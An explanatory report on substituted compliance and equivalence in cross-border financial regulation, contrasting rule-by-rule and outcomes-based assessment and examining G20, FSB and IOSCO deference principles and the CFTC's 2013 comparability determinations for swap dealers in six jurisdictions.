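# Outcomes-based and rule-by-rule assessment of foreign regulation: financial, data and trade precedents, and frontier AI disclosure

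## What a comparability assessment decides

In a comparability assessment, a regulator decides whether another country's rules can stand in for its own. This matters to firms that work in more than one country, because they may owe similar duties to two regulators under rules that have much the same aim but different wording. If the regulator finds the foreign rules good enough, a firm can follow those alone; otherwise it has to follow both sets.

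US regulators use the term substituted compliance when a firm meets a domestic requirement by complying with a comparable foreign one, while the domestic regulator keeps its authority over the firm. The formal finding that allows this is a comparability determination. The European Commission's counterpart is the equivalence decision, a finding that a non-EU country's rules and supervision achieve the same results as the EU's in a given area. Deference is the general term for one authority relying on another's rules or supervision. Data protection law and trade law have related tests, and the same question now arises for frontier AI disclosure duties, which legally require developers of the most capable AI models to publish or report safety frameworks, model information or incidents. Many of the worked precedents come from finance, and a good share of those concern swaps.

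### Swaps and their two US regulators

A swap is a contract to exchange payments that depend on a rate, price or event. A company with a floating-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a floating one, which protects it if rates rise. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. A swap dealer is a firm that enters into swaps as a business.

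In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates most swaps, including interest-rate swaps. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates security-based swaps, roughly those that depend on a single security or loan or on a narrow group of them, such as a credit default swap on one company. Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, established this division.

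Before the 2008 financial crisis, two parties typically agreed a swap by telephone or electronic message, and nobody else knew about it (Schwartz 2013, *The CFTC’s Cross-Border Guidance for Swaps and Substituted Compliance Regime*). In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly failed because of swaps that a subsidiary had traded out of London. To keep it from defaulting, the New York Fed provided over $112.5 billion, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve added almost $70 billion, according to the CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (2013). The G20 governments agreed in 2009 to reform the swaps market, and the United States was early to act.

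Title VII's duties apply to every registered swap dealer, wherever it is headquartered. By July 2013, according to the CFTC, 35 non-US dealers had provisionally registered, and all but one were banks supervised in their home countries or affiliates of such banks. Two jurisdictions' rules can also overlap on a single trade. Schwartz gives the example of a swap between the New York head office of a US dealer and the Paris head office of a French one. If the EU applied its rules to its own dealers' trades, as the CFTC does, both sets of rules would govern the contract.

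For a long time, the SEC applied a territorial rule to foreign firms, which Jackson (2007) summed up in *A System of Selective Substitute Compliance*: whoever enters US capital markets complies with US law. There were exemptions from particular requirements, but foreign firms could generally use them whatever the quality of oversight in their home country (Jackson 2015, *Substituted Compliance*), so the SEC did not have to judge foreign regimes. That changed with a 2007 proposal by two senior SEC staff members, Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, for what they called substituted compliance. Under their scheme, the SEC needed a test to decide which foreign regimes to accept.

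A firm that relies on substituted compliance remains subject to US law. Gibson Dunn's *The SEC's Security-Based Swap "Substituted Compliance" Regime* (2025) warns security-based swap dealers that one breach of a substituted foreign requirement can violate several US provisions at once.

### One rule, two methods

In a rule-by-rule assessment, the assessor matches each domestic requirement with a foreign provision that imposes the same duty. In an outcomes-based assessment, the assessor asks whether the foreign regime achieves the purpose of the domestic requirement, even if its rules differ. The two methods can reach very different conclusions about the same regime.

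Suppose the home rule requires a dealer to give its board a written risk report every quarter. The foreign rule requires one every year, plus an immediate alert to the board whenever the firm's risk changes materially.

A rule-by-rule assessor breaks the home duty into its elements: a written report, on risk, to the board, four times a year. The foreign rule matches every element except the frequency. The assessor gives no credit for the alerts, because the home rule doesn't require them. The assessor records a gap and either refuses a finding of comparability or grants it on condition that the firm writes the three missing reports.

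An outcomes-based assessor has to write down the purpose of the home rule before comparing anything, and the result depends on what gets written.

| Purpose of the home rule, as stated | Does the foreign rule achieve it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The board has a fresh risk report every quarter | No | The purpose repeats the home rule, frequency included |
| The board regularly reviews the whole risk position, even when nothing has gone wrong | Probably not | A slow build-up that never triggers an alert can go unreported for up to a year |
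| The board learns of a serious change in time to act | Yes, and better than the home rule | The alert comes at once; under the home rule the news can wait three months |
| The board oversees the firm's risks | Yes | Almost any reporting rule would |

The foreign law is the same in all four rows. If the purpose is stated as narrowly as in the top row, the outcomes-based method becomes the same as the rule-by-rule one, and if it is stated as broadly as in the bottom row, the method rejects no foreign law. The two middle rows are both fair readings of why someone would write a quarterly reporting rule, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

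An assessor can sometimes find the purpose in the rule's history or the surrounding text. The real CFTC rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Risk Management Program for swap dealers and major swap participants*, requires quarterly risk reports and an immediate report on any material change. The CFTC evidently wanted regular review as well as prompt warning, so alerts alone would be a weak substitute. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013) compared this rule with EU law, under which management received risk reports at least annually. It called the two "generally identical in intent" but kept the quarterly reporting requirement.

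### Three meanings of "outcome"

Part of the trouble is that "outcome" can mean three things. It can mean the rule's stated objective, which here is that the board knows the firm's risks. It can mean the behaviour the rule requires of firms, which is that someone writes the report and directors receive it by a certain date. Or it can mean the rule's measured effect, which would be that dealers fail less often, or lose less, than they would have without the rule.

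Regulators switch between these three meanings. The CFTC wrote in 2013 that its outcomes-based approach would establish whether foreign requirements "achieve the same regulatory objectives", which refers to stated purpose. A commissioner's statement in a later order (CFTC, 2024) refers instead to an outcome comparable to that of complying with the CFTC's own requirements, which sounds more like behaviour, or perhaps effect. The SEC (2021), in its order on the United Kingdom, required "regulatory outcomes that are comparable", which could mean any of the three.

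*Talking the Talk, or Walking the Walk?* (Ellig and Shadab, 2009) takes the most demanding view of outcomes, defining them as the actual benefits created, or harms avoided, for citizens. Reduced fraud is an outcome, while new regulations and enforcement cases are outputs that may or may not reduce fraud. On this view, a regulator should accept a foreign regime only if investors fare about as well under it as under the regulator's own.

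This definition is hard to fault, but they describe several difficulties in applying it. Factors outside a regulator's control affect the numbers, so the assessor has to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of, say, economic growth or a national habit of buying shares. The home regulator may also have no figure of its own to compare with. In 2004 the White House budget office rated the SEC's enforcement programme "Results Not Demonstrated" because, without data on the level of violations, it could not tell whether the programme was working. Swaps add a further obstacle because the harm that matters most is a crisis, and crises are too rare to give two countries meaningful failure rates.

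What regulators do in practice is more modest. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) surveyed its members' methods for a 2015 report and listed the eight "regulatory outcome measures" they used most:

- general analysis of the foreign law
- closer analysis of the provisions in question, as written and as applied
- investor safeguards
- enforcement capability
- supervisory oversight
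- arrangements for international cooperation
- scores from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund
- membership of international organisations

Some of these cover practice as well as written law, and the analysis of cooperation can include a track record. None is a count of losses, frauds or failures. So a regulator that calls its method outcomes-based has usually compared objectives and required behaviour, and the term alone is not evidence that anyone measured an effect.

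### The choices every assessment makes

Stating the purpose also means deciding whom the rule is for. IOSCO gives the example of Australia's securities regulator, which exempts some foreign firms from licensing if they serve only wholesale clients. It assesses the foreign regime for these firms on market integrity and systemic risk, but not on investor protection. A regime could pass that assessment but fail the one used for firms with retail clients.

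A comparability assessment also has a unit of comparison, the amount of law judged at once, which can be a single rule, a category of rules or a whole regime. A wide unit allows one requirement to offset the absence of another. If the foreign country in the invented example also required the chief risk officer to sit on the board, that might make up for the missing quarterly reports, but only if the assessor considers the two provisions together. An outcomes-based assessment that weighs a body of requirements in this way is a holistic assessment.

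The unit of assessment is easy to confuse with the method. The CFTC sorted its requirements into 13 categories and announced an outcomes-based approach, but reserved the right to make findings "on a requirement-by-requirement basis". Schwartz found the combination puzzling and contrasted it with the SEC's proposal for a holistic approach. The two are compatible, because an assessor can take requirements one at a time and still ask what each is for. But assessing each requirement separately means that a stronger rule in one area can't offset a weaker one in another, and such offsetting is much of what a foreign regulator with a differently built system hopes to gain from an outcomes test.

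Authorities set different tests for how similar a foreign regime must be. The CFTC asked for rules "comparable with and as comprehensive as" its own, adding that comparable need not mean identical. The European Commission checks whether the foreign rules are legally binding, allow effective supervision and achieve the same results as the EU's. Australia, according to IOSCO, looks for a regime that is "sufficiently equivalent". The wording of these tests doesn't specify how large a shortfall each authority will tolerate. Some regulators also use international standards as the benchmark, while others use their own rules, which may be stricter.

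Gathering evidence for an assessment takes substantial staff time. For an arrangement with the SEC, the Australian regulator assigned a senior employee full-time to a desk study for two and a half months and then sent an executive to the SEC for a month. Few authorities can do that for every country that applies. Using ratings by international bodies takes less time, but IOSCO notes that a regulator using them relies on work whose quality it cannot verify.

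Authorities differ widely in how much weight they give to supervision. Some regulators in the IOSCO survey considered the foreign supervisor's day-to-day oversight important, while others did not assess it at all, and some cared more about enforcement powers. This choice can decide the outcome of an assessment, for example when two countries have the same reporting rule on paper but nobody reads the reports in one of them.

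A positive finding can come with conditions, which are extra duties that usually fill a gap in the foreign rules or give the home regulator information it needs. Conditions give the assessor an option between full acceptance and refusal. The European Commission can likewise grant equivalence in part, for a limited time or subject to conditions. However, a firm that must meet enough conditions is again complying with two sets of rules.

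Foreign laws can change after they have been assessed. Some authorities repeat the assessment every four to five years, according to IOSCO, while others wait for the foreign regulator to notify them of changes. Relying on notification depends on the foreign regulator recognising which changes matter to the assessing authority's finding.

### Two ways to be wrong

An assessor can mistakenly accept a regime that is weaker than the home one or reject one that is adequate. Ellig and Shadab argued that Tafara and Peterson's criteria, which centred on comparing laws, regulatory philosophy and enforcement activity, invited both mistakes. A foreign regulator with similar laws might still fail to protect investors because of market conditions, government structure or culture, while one with quite different laws might protect them just as well. Rule-by-rule assessment is therefore open to both mistakes.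 It tends to reject unfamiliar systems, and it does little to prevent an assessor from accepting a regime whose rules match on paper but are not enforced. Outcomes-based assessment is more likely to fail because the purpose is stated so broadly that every regime passes.

When a regulator wrongly accepts a foreign regime as comparable, the harm falls on the foreign firm's customers and counterparties in the home market, on domestic competitors still bound by the stricter rule, and in a bad enough case on taxpayers. AIG's near-failure shows how losses on trades run from London can lead to a rescue by the US government, although it did not result from a mistaken comparability finding.

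Wrongful rejection first hurts the firm, which pays for two compliance systems and passes on what it can. The sums may be large. IOSCO cites a survey of ten firms that used a mutual recognition scheme between Australia and New Zealand for securities offerings, and those able to quantify their savings put them at roughly 55 to 95 per cent. These firms had chosen to use the scheme, so the sample is hardly neutral, but the direction is believable. Clients can also lose access. The CFTC's clearing requirement, under which a trade goes through a clearinghouse that stands between the two sides and guarantees it, took effect for many firms in October 2013. The CFTC had not yet decided whether to allow substituted compliance, and Schwartz reports that some non-US firms stopped dealing with US swap dealers and trading moved to the dealers' foreign affiliates. The effect on the market was much the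 same as if the CFTC had rejected the foreign rules.

Some groups worry more that a regulator will refuse to rely on an adequate foreign regime, and others that it will rely on a weak one. In April 2013 nine financial regulators wrote to the US Treasury Secretary that applying domestic rules to trades under broadly equivalent foreign regimes was "not sustainable" and would fragment the market. Twenty-five organisations from several countries replied that the nine seemed to care more about fragmentation than about managing global financial risk. The CFTC quoted both letters in its guidance. Regulators probably face more pressure to avoid duplication, because a bank running two reporting systems can already calculate what the second one costs, while the people a weak foreign regime would harm may not find out until it fails.

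## G20, FSB and IOSCO principles on relying on foreign rules

### From Pittsburgh to St Petersburg

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, the G20 leaders agreed to reform over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which are privately negotiated contracts such as swaps. They agreed that standardised contracts "should be traded on exchanges or electronic trading platforms, where appropriate", as the ODRG (2014), a group of twelve authorities that regulate these markets, later put it. The package also covered central clearing, trade reporting, and extra capital and collateral for trades that no clearinghouse guarantees. Each country would write its own rules, and the CFTC recalled in a case study for IOSCO's *Market Fragmentation & Cross-border Regulation* (2019) that the aim was for these to be "consistent", not identical.

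The leaders had agreed on what each country would require, but not on what should happen when two countries' rules covered the same trade. By 2013 finance ministers were arguing about it. The British, German and Japanese ministers were among those who signed the April letter to the US Treasury, according to Hamilton (2013). That month regulators from ten jurisdictions issued a joint statement, the CFTC's *Report to the G-20 Meeting of Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2013), supporting "robust and consistent standards in and across jurisdictions". In early September the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20, urged regulators to cooperate so that they could "defer to each other's rules where these achieve similar outcomes" (FSB 2013).

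The leaders took up the idea at St Petersburg a few days later. The G20 (2013) agreed that regulators "should be able to defer to each other" when "the quality of their respective regulatory and enforcement regimes" justifies it. They should do so "based on similar outcomes, in a non-discriminatory way", and with "due respect to home country regulation regimes". The FSB and IOSCO have quoted the G20's statement since then.

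The G20 leaders' sentence on deference commits nobody to very much. "Should be able to" refers to legal powers, so a regulator that has the power to defer and never uses it has arguably done what the leaders asked. They did not define an outcome or name anyone to decide whether deference is justified, which leaves that decision to the assessing authority. They did mention enforcement alongside regulation, so comparing legal texts alone falls short of what they had in mind. IOSCO's *Good Practices on Processes for Deference* (2020) puts the sentence in quotation marks but includes the word "supervisory" between "regulatory" and "enforcement", which is not in the leaders' original.

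*Insurance, Non-Bank SIFIs Get G-20 Scrutiny*, a note on the summit by the consultancy FedFin, says its analysts understood the pledge on regulatory coordination to be an attempt to make the CFTC give way on substituted compliance. This is hearsay, though it fits the April letter. If it is right, the pressure was about how generous the CFTC would be, because its July guidance had already announced an outcomes-based method.

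### One year on

In May 2014 the FSB's chairman asked every member jurisdiction to describe its powers to defer to other jurisdictions' OTC derivatives rules. The FSB's *Jurisdictions’ ability to defer to each other’s OTC derivatives market regulatory regimes* (2014) reports the replies of all 19, counting the EU as one. Fourteen had some power to defer. Argentina, Brazil, China, India and Indonesia reported none, although all five had agreed to the St Petersburg sentence on deference as G20 members. By July 2014 only Australia, Canada and the United States (through the CFTC) had deference arrangements in force.

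Most of the 14 told the FSB that they would consider the "outcomes or impact" of the foreign regime rather than look for identical rules, though some also took the details of the rules into account. All of them first wanted an agreement on information sharing or supervisory cooperation. The EU and Switzerland also considered whether the other country offered deference or market access in return, which does not measure how well that country regulates.

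The low count is weak evidence that the St Petersburg statement failed, because some authorities were waiting for their own rules and the foreign ones to be final. The regulators' own report is stronger evidence. In September 2014, a year after their leaders had made similar outcomes the basis for deference, the ODRG's members were "continuing to discuss regulatory outcomes" and the role of international standards, and were still considering "how deference to foreign regimes will work in practice".

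### IOSCO's three tools

IOSCO's task force on cross-border regulation surveyed 37 regulators and sorted their approaches into three tools in its 2015 report.

| Tool | Who assesses whom | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| National treatment | Nobody assesses the foreign regime; the host regulator oversees the firm directly | Get a host licence and follow host rules as a domestic firm would, apart from any exemptions |
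| Recognition | The host regulator assesses the home regime; if recognition is mutual, each regulator assesses the other's | Rely on home rules where the host recognises them, and meet the host's terms |
| Passporting | The home regulator checks the firm against rules common to all members | Get one licence at home, usually give notice, and operate in the other member jurisdictions |

Hong Kong's licensing law is an example of national treatment. A firm that actively markets a regulated activity to the Hong Kong public needs a Hong Kong licence, even if it does so from abroad. National treatment can include concessions. For example, the United States lets many foreign companies that sell securities there file accounts under international accounting standards instead of American ones. Such concessions generally don't depend on the quality of the home regulator, so the host country doesn't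 have to assess it.

Recognition does require that judgement. Singapore admits a foreign investment fund only if the law and practice of the fund's home country protect investors at least as well as Singapore's do. Under mutual recognition, the home regulator remains the firm's main supervisor and the host relies on it more heavily. Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru link their stock exchanges in this way, and brokers and issuers remain under their home authorities.

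With passporting, the hard bargaining happens earlier, when members agree on common rules. After that, a host regulator has little scope to refuse a firm that another member has licensed. IOSCO knew of only one passporting arrangement under a treaty, the EU's, and doubted that others could easily copy it. Most Canadian provinces run a similar system among themselves.

IOSCO has classified substituted compliance inconsistently. In 2015 it used the CFTC's scheme as an example of assessment under recognition, but in 2019 and 2020 it listed substituted compliance under national treatment. Both classifications are defensible, because the firm stays registered with the host regulator and answerable to it, as under national treatment, but the host still has to assess the foreign rules, as under recognition.

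### What the texts mean by an outcome

The G20, FSB and IOSCO texts all favour assessing foreign rules by their outcomes, but none prescribes a procedure for doing so. IOSCO found in 2015 that many regulators ask whether a foreign regime achieves similar outcomes "as opposed to focusing on a line-by-line comparison". IOSCO was describing practice, and expressly declined to offer its account as a model or as guidance.

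In the practice it described, the host regulator lists the outcomes it wants, chooses the aspects of the foreign regime that will serve as evidence, gathers material on them and compares the material with a benchmark. The host can list only outcomes that it achieves itself. The common choices were investor protection, market integrity, less systemic risk, less regulatory arbitrage (firms moving business to wherever the rules are lightest) and effective measures against money laundering.

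These are about as broad as "the board oversees the firm's risks" in the earlier quarterly-report example, and nearly all developed countries' laws would meet them. The decision therefore depends mostly on the benchmark stage, where IOSCO found no consensus on which benchmarks to use or how many. Some regulators also thought it important to consider how the other country might retaliate against a refusal.

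The 2015 report includes two cases in which regulators took different approaches. Australia and the SEC compared the general outcomes of their regimes for brokers and market operators, found that their conduct rules for retail clients differed, and limited recognition to wholesale clients in Australia. Hong Kong and Malaysia compared their rules for Islamic investment funds and generally applied the stricter one where the rules differed. The second approach is hard to distinguish from a rule-by-rule assessment, and a fund manager gets little benefit from a finding of similarity if it must still meet the stricter requirement.

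By 2020 IOSCO was more willing to generalise, and it reported from a new survey a general consensus that deference processes are typically outcomes-based, risk-sensitive, transparent, cooperative and flexible enough to let the foreign country amend its law. Authorities look for "outcomes that are generally similar to those achieved by the domestic regime" in investor protection, market integrity and the reduction of systemic risk. In a footnote, IOSCO explained that the assessor concentrates on "the outcomes of the legal texts and supervisory and enforcement practices" rather than "necessarily" expecting line-by-line comparisons. The assessor therefore infers outcomes from reading the law and observing the supervisor, and the word "necessarily" means that authorities can still compare rules line by line.

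In the 2019 survey, most authorities with a recognition system called their assessments outcome-based, but IOSCO noted that they still analysed the foreign framework extensively, "sometimes on a requirement-by-requirement basis".

The 2020 report also set out eleven good practices, nearly all worded as steps that authorities "could consider". They include publishing the criteria, agreeing a rough timetable, giving reasons for a refusal, deferring in part where full deference isn't possible, and giving the market notice before withdrawing a finding. Each authority still chooses its own outcomes and benchmarks, how large a difference to tolerate, and whether to defer at all.

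### Did the texts change anything?

Deference had become more common by 2019. IOSCO surveyed 37 board members and observers and received 25 replies, in which only two jurisdictions said they still relied on national treatment alone. By October 2018, the European Commission had granted equivalence to 35 jurisdictions across eight areas of securities and accounting law. By then, the EU's markets authority had also recognised 34 foreign clearinghouses from 16 jurisdictions.

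Comparing these figures with the three jurisdictions of 2014 doesn't give a growth rate, because the FSB counted only arrangements on OTC derivatives. The figures also measure only the number of decisions, not how carefully they were made.

The increase in deference is harder to attribute to the G20 or IOSCO. Their texts are not binding, and IOSCO conceded in 2015 that regulators are "ultimately subject and accountable to domestic stakeholders". By then many countries had also finished writing their swaps rules, so regulators had more foreign law to assess and firms had more duplication to complain about. Deference would probably have grown somewhat anyway.

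The St Petersburg sentence did not stop regulators from asserting control over foreign firms when they had strong reasons to do so. The CFTC's rules on swap trading platforms took effect in October 2013, the month after the summit, and many non-US firms avoided American counterparties to stay outside them. According to figures from the industry association ISDA, cited by IOSCO, the share of cleared euro interest-rate swaps traded between US and European parties fell from 29 per cent in September to 9 per cent in October. In a 2019 case study, the CFTC itself blamed the way it had applied its trading rules abroad. The EU also moved towards more control. It had relied fully on home regulators to supervise foreign clearinghouses, but a later law gave its markets authority direct powers over those that it considers systemically important.

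The influence is easier to trace in procedure. In 2015 IOSCO proposed a shared repository of recognition decisions, and by 2020 it was drawing on one. In the 2019 survey, authorities that had been assessed complained that nobody had told them the criteria, and some had gone through an assessment before learning they didn't need one. Several of the 2020 practices address those complaints. The clearer process is useful, but it doesn't oblige authorities to decide more generously.

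### What common standards can settle

The best argument for common standards is that they make it easier to state a rule's purpose, which is the hardest part of an outcomes-based assessment. If both countries have adopted the same international standard, the assessor can take the purpose from a text that neither country wrote for the assessment.

Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore offer the best evidence for this. In October 2016 they set up a joint platform to assess one another's rules on margin, the collateral that parties to a swap post in case one of them defaults. All four had based their rules on a standard issued by IOSCO and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The four authorities used a single questionnaire and compared their rules under eight categories taken from the standard instead of line by line. They timed their decisions to come out together, but each kept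 full discretion over its own. They told IOSCO that the process was more efficient and that it worked because the standard was detailed enough to leave "few additional considerations for domestic calibration".

Other countries started from the same margin standard, but their rules ended up further apart. Some decided which firms to cover by the type of firm, others by its role in the derivatives market, and they introduced the rules at different times. Countries also implemented the shared commitment to report trades differently. Some require one party to report and others require both, and the data fields and deadlines differ too. The United States and the EU disputed clearinghouse margin from 2013 to 2016, even though both worked from the same detailed principles for clearinghouses.

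IOSCO found in 2015 that regulators seldom used international standards as benchmarks for assessing foreign rules, possibly because standards are not legally binding and often lack detail. Yet most of the jurisdictions that answered the FSB in 2014 said they would check whether a foreign country applied the clearinghouse principles or other relevant standards. These findings are compatible because the FSB asked only about OTC derivatives, where some standards are unusually specific, and because an authority can check for adherence to a standard without treating the result as decisive.

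The more detailed a standard is, the more it seems to help, which limits its value for the outcomes-based method in particular. Countries that follow a very detailed text end up with similar rules, which might well have passed a rule-by-rule assessment too. Under a loose commitment, such as Pittsburgh's trading on platforms "where appropriate", two countries can comply and still disagree about what the commitment was for. Between these extremes, the standard sets a minimum, and disputes tend to concern what the home country has added to it. IOSCO accepted in 2020 that assessing authorities may want such additions, for example a rule that fund managers keep clients' assets separate. The assessor then has to decide whether a foreign regime can do without the addition, which again requires saying what it is for, this time without a shared text.

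## How the CFTC judged six foreign regimes in 2013

On 20 December 2013 the CFTC approved comparability determinations for swap dealers from Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. The CFTC's own exemption sparing non-US dealers from some of its rules expired the next day, according to *CFTC Issues Cross-Border Substituted Compliance Determinations* (Nazareth, 2014). Where the CFTC made no finding and gave no extra time, dealers had to follow the US rules at once.

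The CFTC had set out its procedure in guidance that July. The December notices show how it applied that procedure to actual foreign law.

### The procedure in the July guidance

The CFTC allowed foreign regulators, non-US firms alone or in groups, US banks on behalf of their foreign branches, and trade associations to apply for a comparability finding. Applicants had to supply the relevant foreign laws, rules and policies, along with their own assessment of whether the foreign and US regimes had comparable objectives. A positive finding would cover every eligible firm in the jurisdiction, regardless of who had applied.

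The CFTC would compare the two sets of law in 13 categories of obligation. Its guidance separates entity-level requirements, which concern the firm as a whole, from transaction-level requirements, which concern individual trades. Substituted compliance was not available for reports on large commodity positions or for rules on conduct towards customers, as Nazareth notes. If those two drop out and recordkeeping counts once, the 13 appear to be:

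- at entity level: capital, the chief compliance officer, risk management, recordkeeping, and reporting of swap data to a repository
- at transaction level: clearing, margin for uncleared swaps, trade execution, trading documentation, portfolio reconciliation and compression, real-time public reporting, trade confirmation, and daily trading records

The CFTC named four factors for judging whether foreign rules were comparable to its own and as comprehensive: how comprehensive the foreign requirements were, their scope and objectives, how comprehensive the foreign regulator's supervision was, and whether the foreign authorities had the power to enforce the rules. The last two concern what happens after a legislature or regulator has written the rules. The CFTC did not weight the factors and said it would consider anything else relevant.

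The CFTC would start its comparison from objectives. It would look first for foreign rules written for swaps, but it accepted that a country might reach the same objectives through general banking supervision. If the foreign regime lacked an element that the CFTC considered critical, the CFTC could refuse, work with the foreign regulator on a rule change, or require dealers to keep extra records or send it summary reports. Such reports would let it "monitor whether the regulatory outcomes are being achieved", which comes close to a proposal to check results.

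The CFTC also expected to sign a supervisory arrangement with each foreign regulator, covering access to information, on-site visits and notice of certain events. It promised to revisit each finding within four years.

### Outcomes, one requirement at a time

The CFTC's stated reason for reserving the right to decide requirement by requirement under an outcomes-based approach was partly practical. Other countries were introducing their swap reforms in stages, and many had moved fastest on trade reporting, so judging a whole regime would have meant waiting. That is a good reason to decide early on the parts that are ready, but it doesn't explain why the CFTC divided the finished parts so finely.

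The CFTC had received objections from both sides. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, complained that the CFTC was applying substituted compliance "chapter by chapter", which it considered contrary to the EU's concept of equivalence. Several other commenters wanted the CFTC to review each foreign legal regime as a whole. Advocacy groups such as Better Markets and Public Citizen asked for a more rigorous test that would, for example, examine a country's enforcement history.

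In the notice on EU entity-level rules, the CFTC considered "each regulation individually" within risk management, one of the 13 categories, and made seven separate findings rather than one for the whole category. It then excluded single paragraphs of some of those regulations from its findings.

### Three findings on EU law

For each US rule in the EU notice, the CFTC describes what the rule requires, states its regulatory objective, lists the EU provisions that the applicant put forward, and gives its finding. Having to state each rule's objective separates this procedure from a checklist.

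The first rule requires a dealer to appoint a chief compliance officer, whom only the board or a senior officer can remove. The officer must meet the board at least once a year and prepare an annual compliance report, which goes to the CFTC certified under penalty of law as accurate and complete. The CFTC described the objective as ensuring that each dealer has a qualified, independent officer with the authority to run its compliance policies, correct breaches and report every year. EU law, mainly the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), required an independent compliance function under a qualified officer, with written reports to senior management at least annually. The CFTC found this comparable except for the duty to certify the annual report and send it to the CFTC. A dealer could meet that duty by certifying and sending the report it already wrote under EU law.

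The risk-management rule is meant to stop dealers from failing. The CFTC considered four elements critical: defined categories of risk, approved limits for each, an independent risk unit, and periodic oversight by senior management and the board. It found all four in EU law but still required quarterly risk reports. A dealer that reported once a year under EU law might therefore have to write three more reports and give them to its senior management, its board and the CFTC.

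That exception goes further than the CFTC's stated objective of "periodic" oversight, which need not be quarterly and which the CFTC had just found that EU law provided. The US rule also requires senior management to approve the firm's risk limits every quarter. The CFTC accepted the EU provisions on this point, although none of those listed in the notice sets that frequency.

The third rule concerns position limits, which cap the size of a trader's holding in a commodity contract. Dealers must have written procedures for monitoring their positions against the limits, including an early warning system and a way to report breaches to senior management. The European Commission and ESMA, which had applied jointly, cited no EU rule on this subject. They relied on the general duties behind the first two findings, which require a firm's compliance function to check that its procedures secure compliance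 with its regulatory obligations and make senior management responsible for the result. They argued that those obligations include US position limits. The CFTC acknowledged that the EU standards were "not specific to the issue of position limit compliance", and the provisions it cited do not require an early warning system, but it found the standards comparable without exception.

### Why the third match was looser

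One likely reason is that the CFTC gave up very little. The position limits themselves remained in force, and the CFTC reminded dealers to comply with them strictly. A dealer that monitored its positions badly and exceeded a limit would still have broken US law. The reports have no such backstop, because if a dealer doesn't send one, the CFTC lacks the information.

The exceptions also mostly concern information for US authorities. Besides the two reports, the CFTC excluded the duties to open records to its own staff and to other US officials. It reasoned that these rules could not achieve their purpose unless US authorities could see the records. An EU law is unlikely to require a dealer to report to US authorities, so these exceptions were almost inevitable and are poor evidence that EU law was weak. The CFTC made the same exception for Hong Kong, although the supervisor there already collected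 internal risk exposure reports and quarterly capital returns from banks, according to the CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Hong Kong* (2013).

This explanation doesn't fit every finding, though. A second EU notice covers transaction-level rules, including portfolio reconciliation, in which two parties compare their records of the swaps between them. Under the US rule, dealers must tell the CFTC about valuation disputes above $20 million that remain unresolved after three or five business days, depending on the counterparty. Under the EU rule, they told EU authorities about disputes above €15 million that had lasted at least 15 business days. The CFTC found the two regimes comparable without exception, even though the EU reports didn't go to the CFTC and could arrive more than a week later. CFTC staff had already called the two sets of rules "essentially identical" in a letter that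 July, which may have settled the question before the formal assessment began.

The CFTC's more generous findings often depend on a change of wording. In several places, it stated an objective and then found that foreign law achieved a broader version of it.

| US rule | Objective as first stated | Wording in the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | The officer reports directly to the board or the senior officer | The officer reports to "a sufficiently senior function" |
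| Compliance officer | The officer reports annually to the CFTC and to the board or senior officer | EU: reports annually, with no recipient named. Hong Kong: reports "regularly" |
| Business continuity | The firm can carry out its recovery plan within one business day, if necessary | EU: the firm can carry it out "in a timely manner" |

Each change is small and may be reasonable. But a firm that needs three days to recover from a disruption would fail the CFTC's first version of the business continuity objective and could arguably satisfy the second. As in the invented example of the quarterly board report, the result depends on how broadly the assessor states the purpose.

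The CFTC didn't need to broaden anything for position limits, because a general duty to comply with the law covers every specific duty. It used the same reasoning to accept EU law in place of its rule on supervising staff. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would let one sentence of EU law replace most of the CFTC's rules on internal controls, since those rules exist largely to make firms comply. The quarterly reports show that the CFTC was unwilling to go that far.

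### Results for the six jurisdictions

The table follows Nazareth's summary of the determinations, with details from the CFTC's notices. "No finding" covers both refusals and postponements.

| Requirement | Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Switzerland | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief compliance officer | Comparable, except annual report to the CFTC | Comparable, except annual report to the CFTC | Comparable, except annual report to the CFTC |
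| Risk management programme | Comparable, except quarterly exposure reports | Comparable, except quarterly exposure reports | Comparable, except quarterly exposure reports |
| Position-limit monitoring, supervision of staff, business continuity, conflicts of interest | Comparable | Comparable | Comparable |
| Recordkeeping and availability of information | Comparable, with direct US access to records | Comparable, with direct US access to records | Comparable, with direct US access to records |
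| Trade confirmation, portfolio reconciliation and compression | No finding | Comparable | No finding |
| Daily trading records | No finding | Comparable, except pre-trade records | Comparable |
| Trading documentation | No finding | Comparable for confirmation and valuation only | Comparable, except certain disclosures on clearing and on the winding-up of failed firms |
| Clearing, trade execution, margin, real-time public reporting | No finding | No finding | No finding |
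| Limits on restrictive clearing agreements with customers | No finding | No finding | No finding |
| Capital | No finding | No finding | No finding |
| Swap data reporting | No finding | No finding | No finding |

The gaps have different causes. The CFTC declined the EU's request on clearing and real-time reporting because it saw no EU rules in force to compare. The EU expected to have a clearing requirement by the third quarter of 2014. The CFTC could not compare foreign capital rules with its own because it had not finished writing them. It postponed its decisions on swap data reporting to separate notices, and its staff gave some dealers temporary relief by letter in the meantime.

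A positive finding also did not help every firm or every trade. Nazareth explains that US dealers could not use substituted compliance for entity-level rules, even in their foreign branches. For transaction-level rules, its availability depended on the counterparty. The CFTC also let dealers follow a foreign rule in place of the US one only if the foreign rule legally applied to them.

The six legal systems received almost identical results at entity level. The main difference visible in the notices is a small one in the CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Australia* (2013), which required dealers to prepare and sign an annual compliance report as well as send one, apparently because none of the Australian provisions put forward required such a report.

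This uniformity may reflect real similarities in the countries' internal-control rules, since nearly all the non-US dealers were banks or bank affiliates, and bank supervisors in many countries work from common principles. Or the CFTC may have stated its objectives too broadly to tell the regimes apart.

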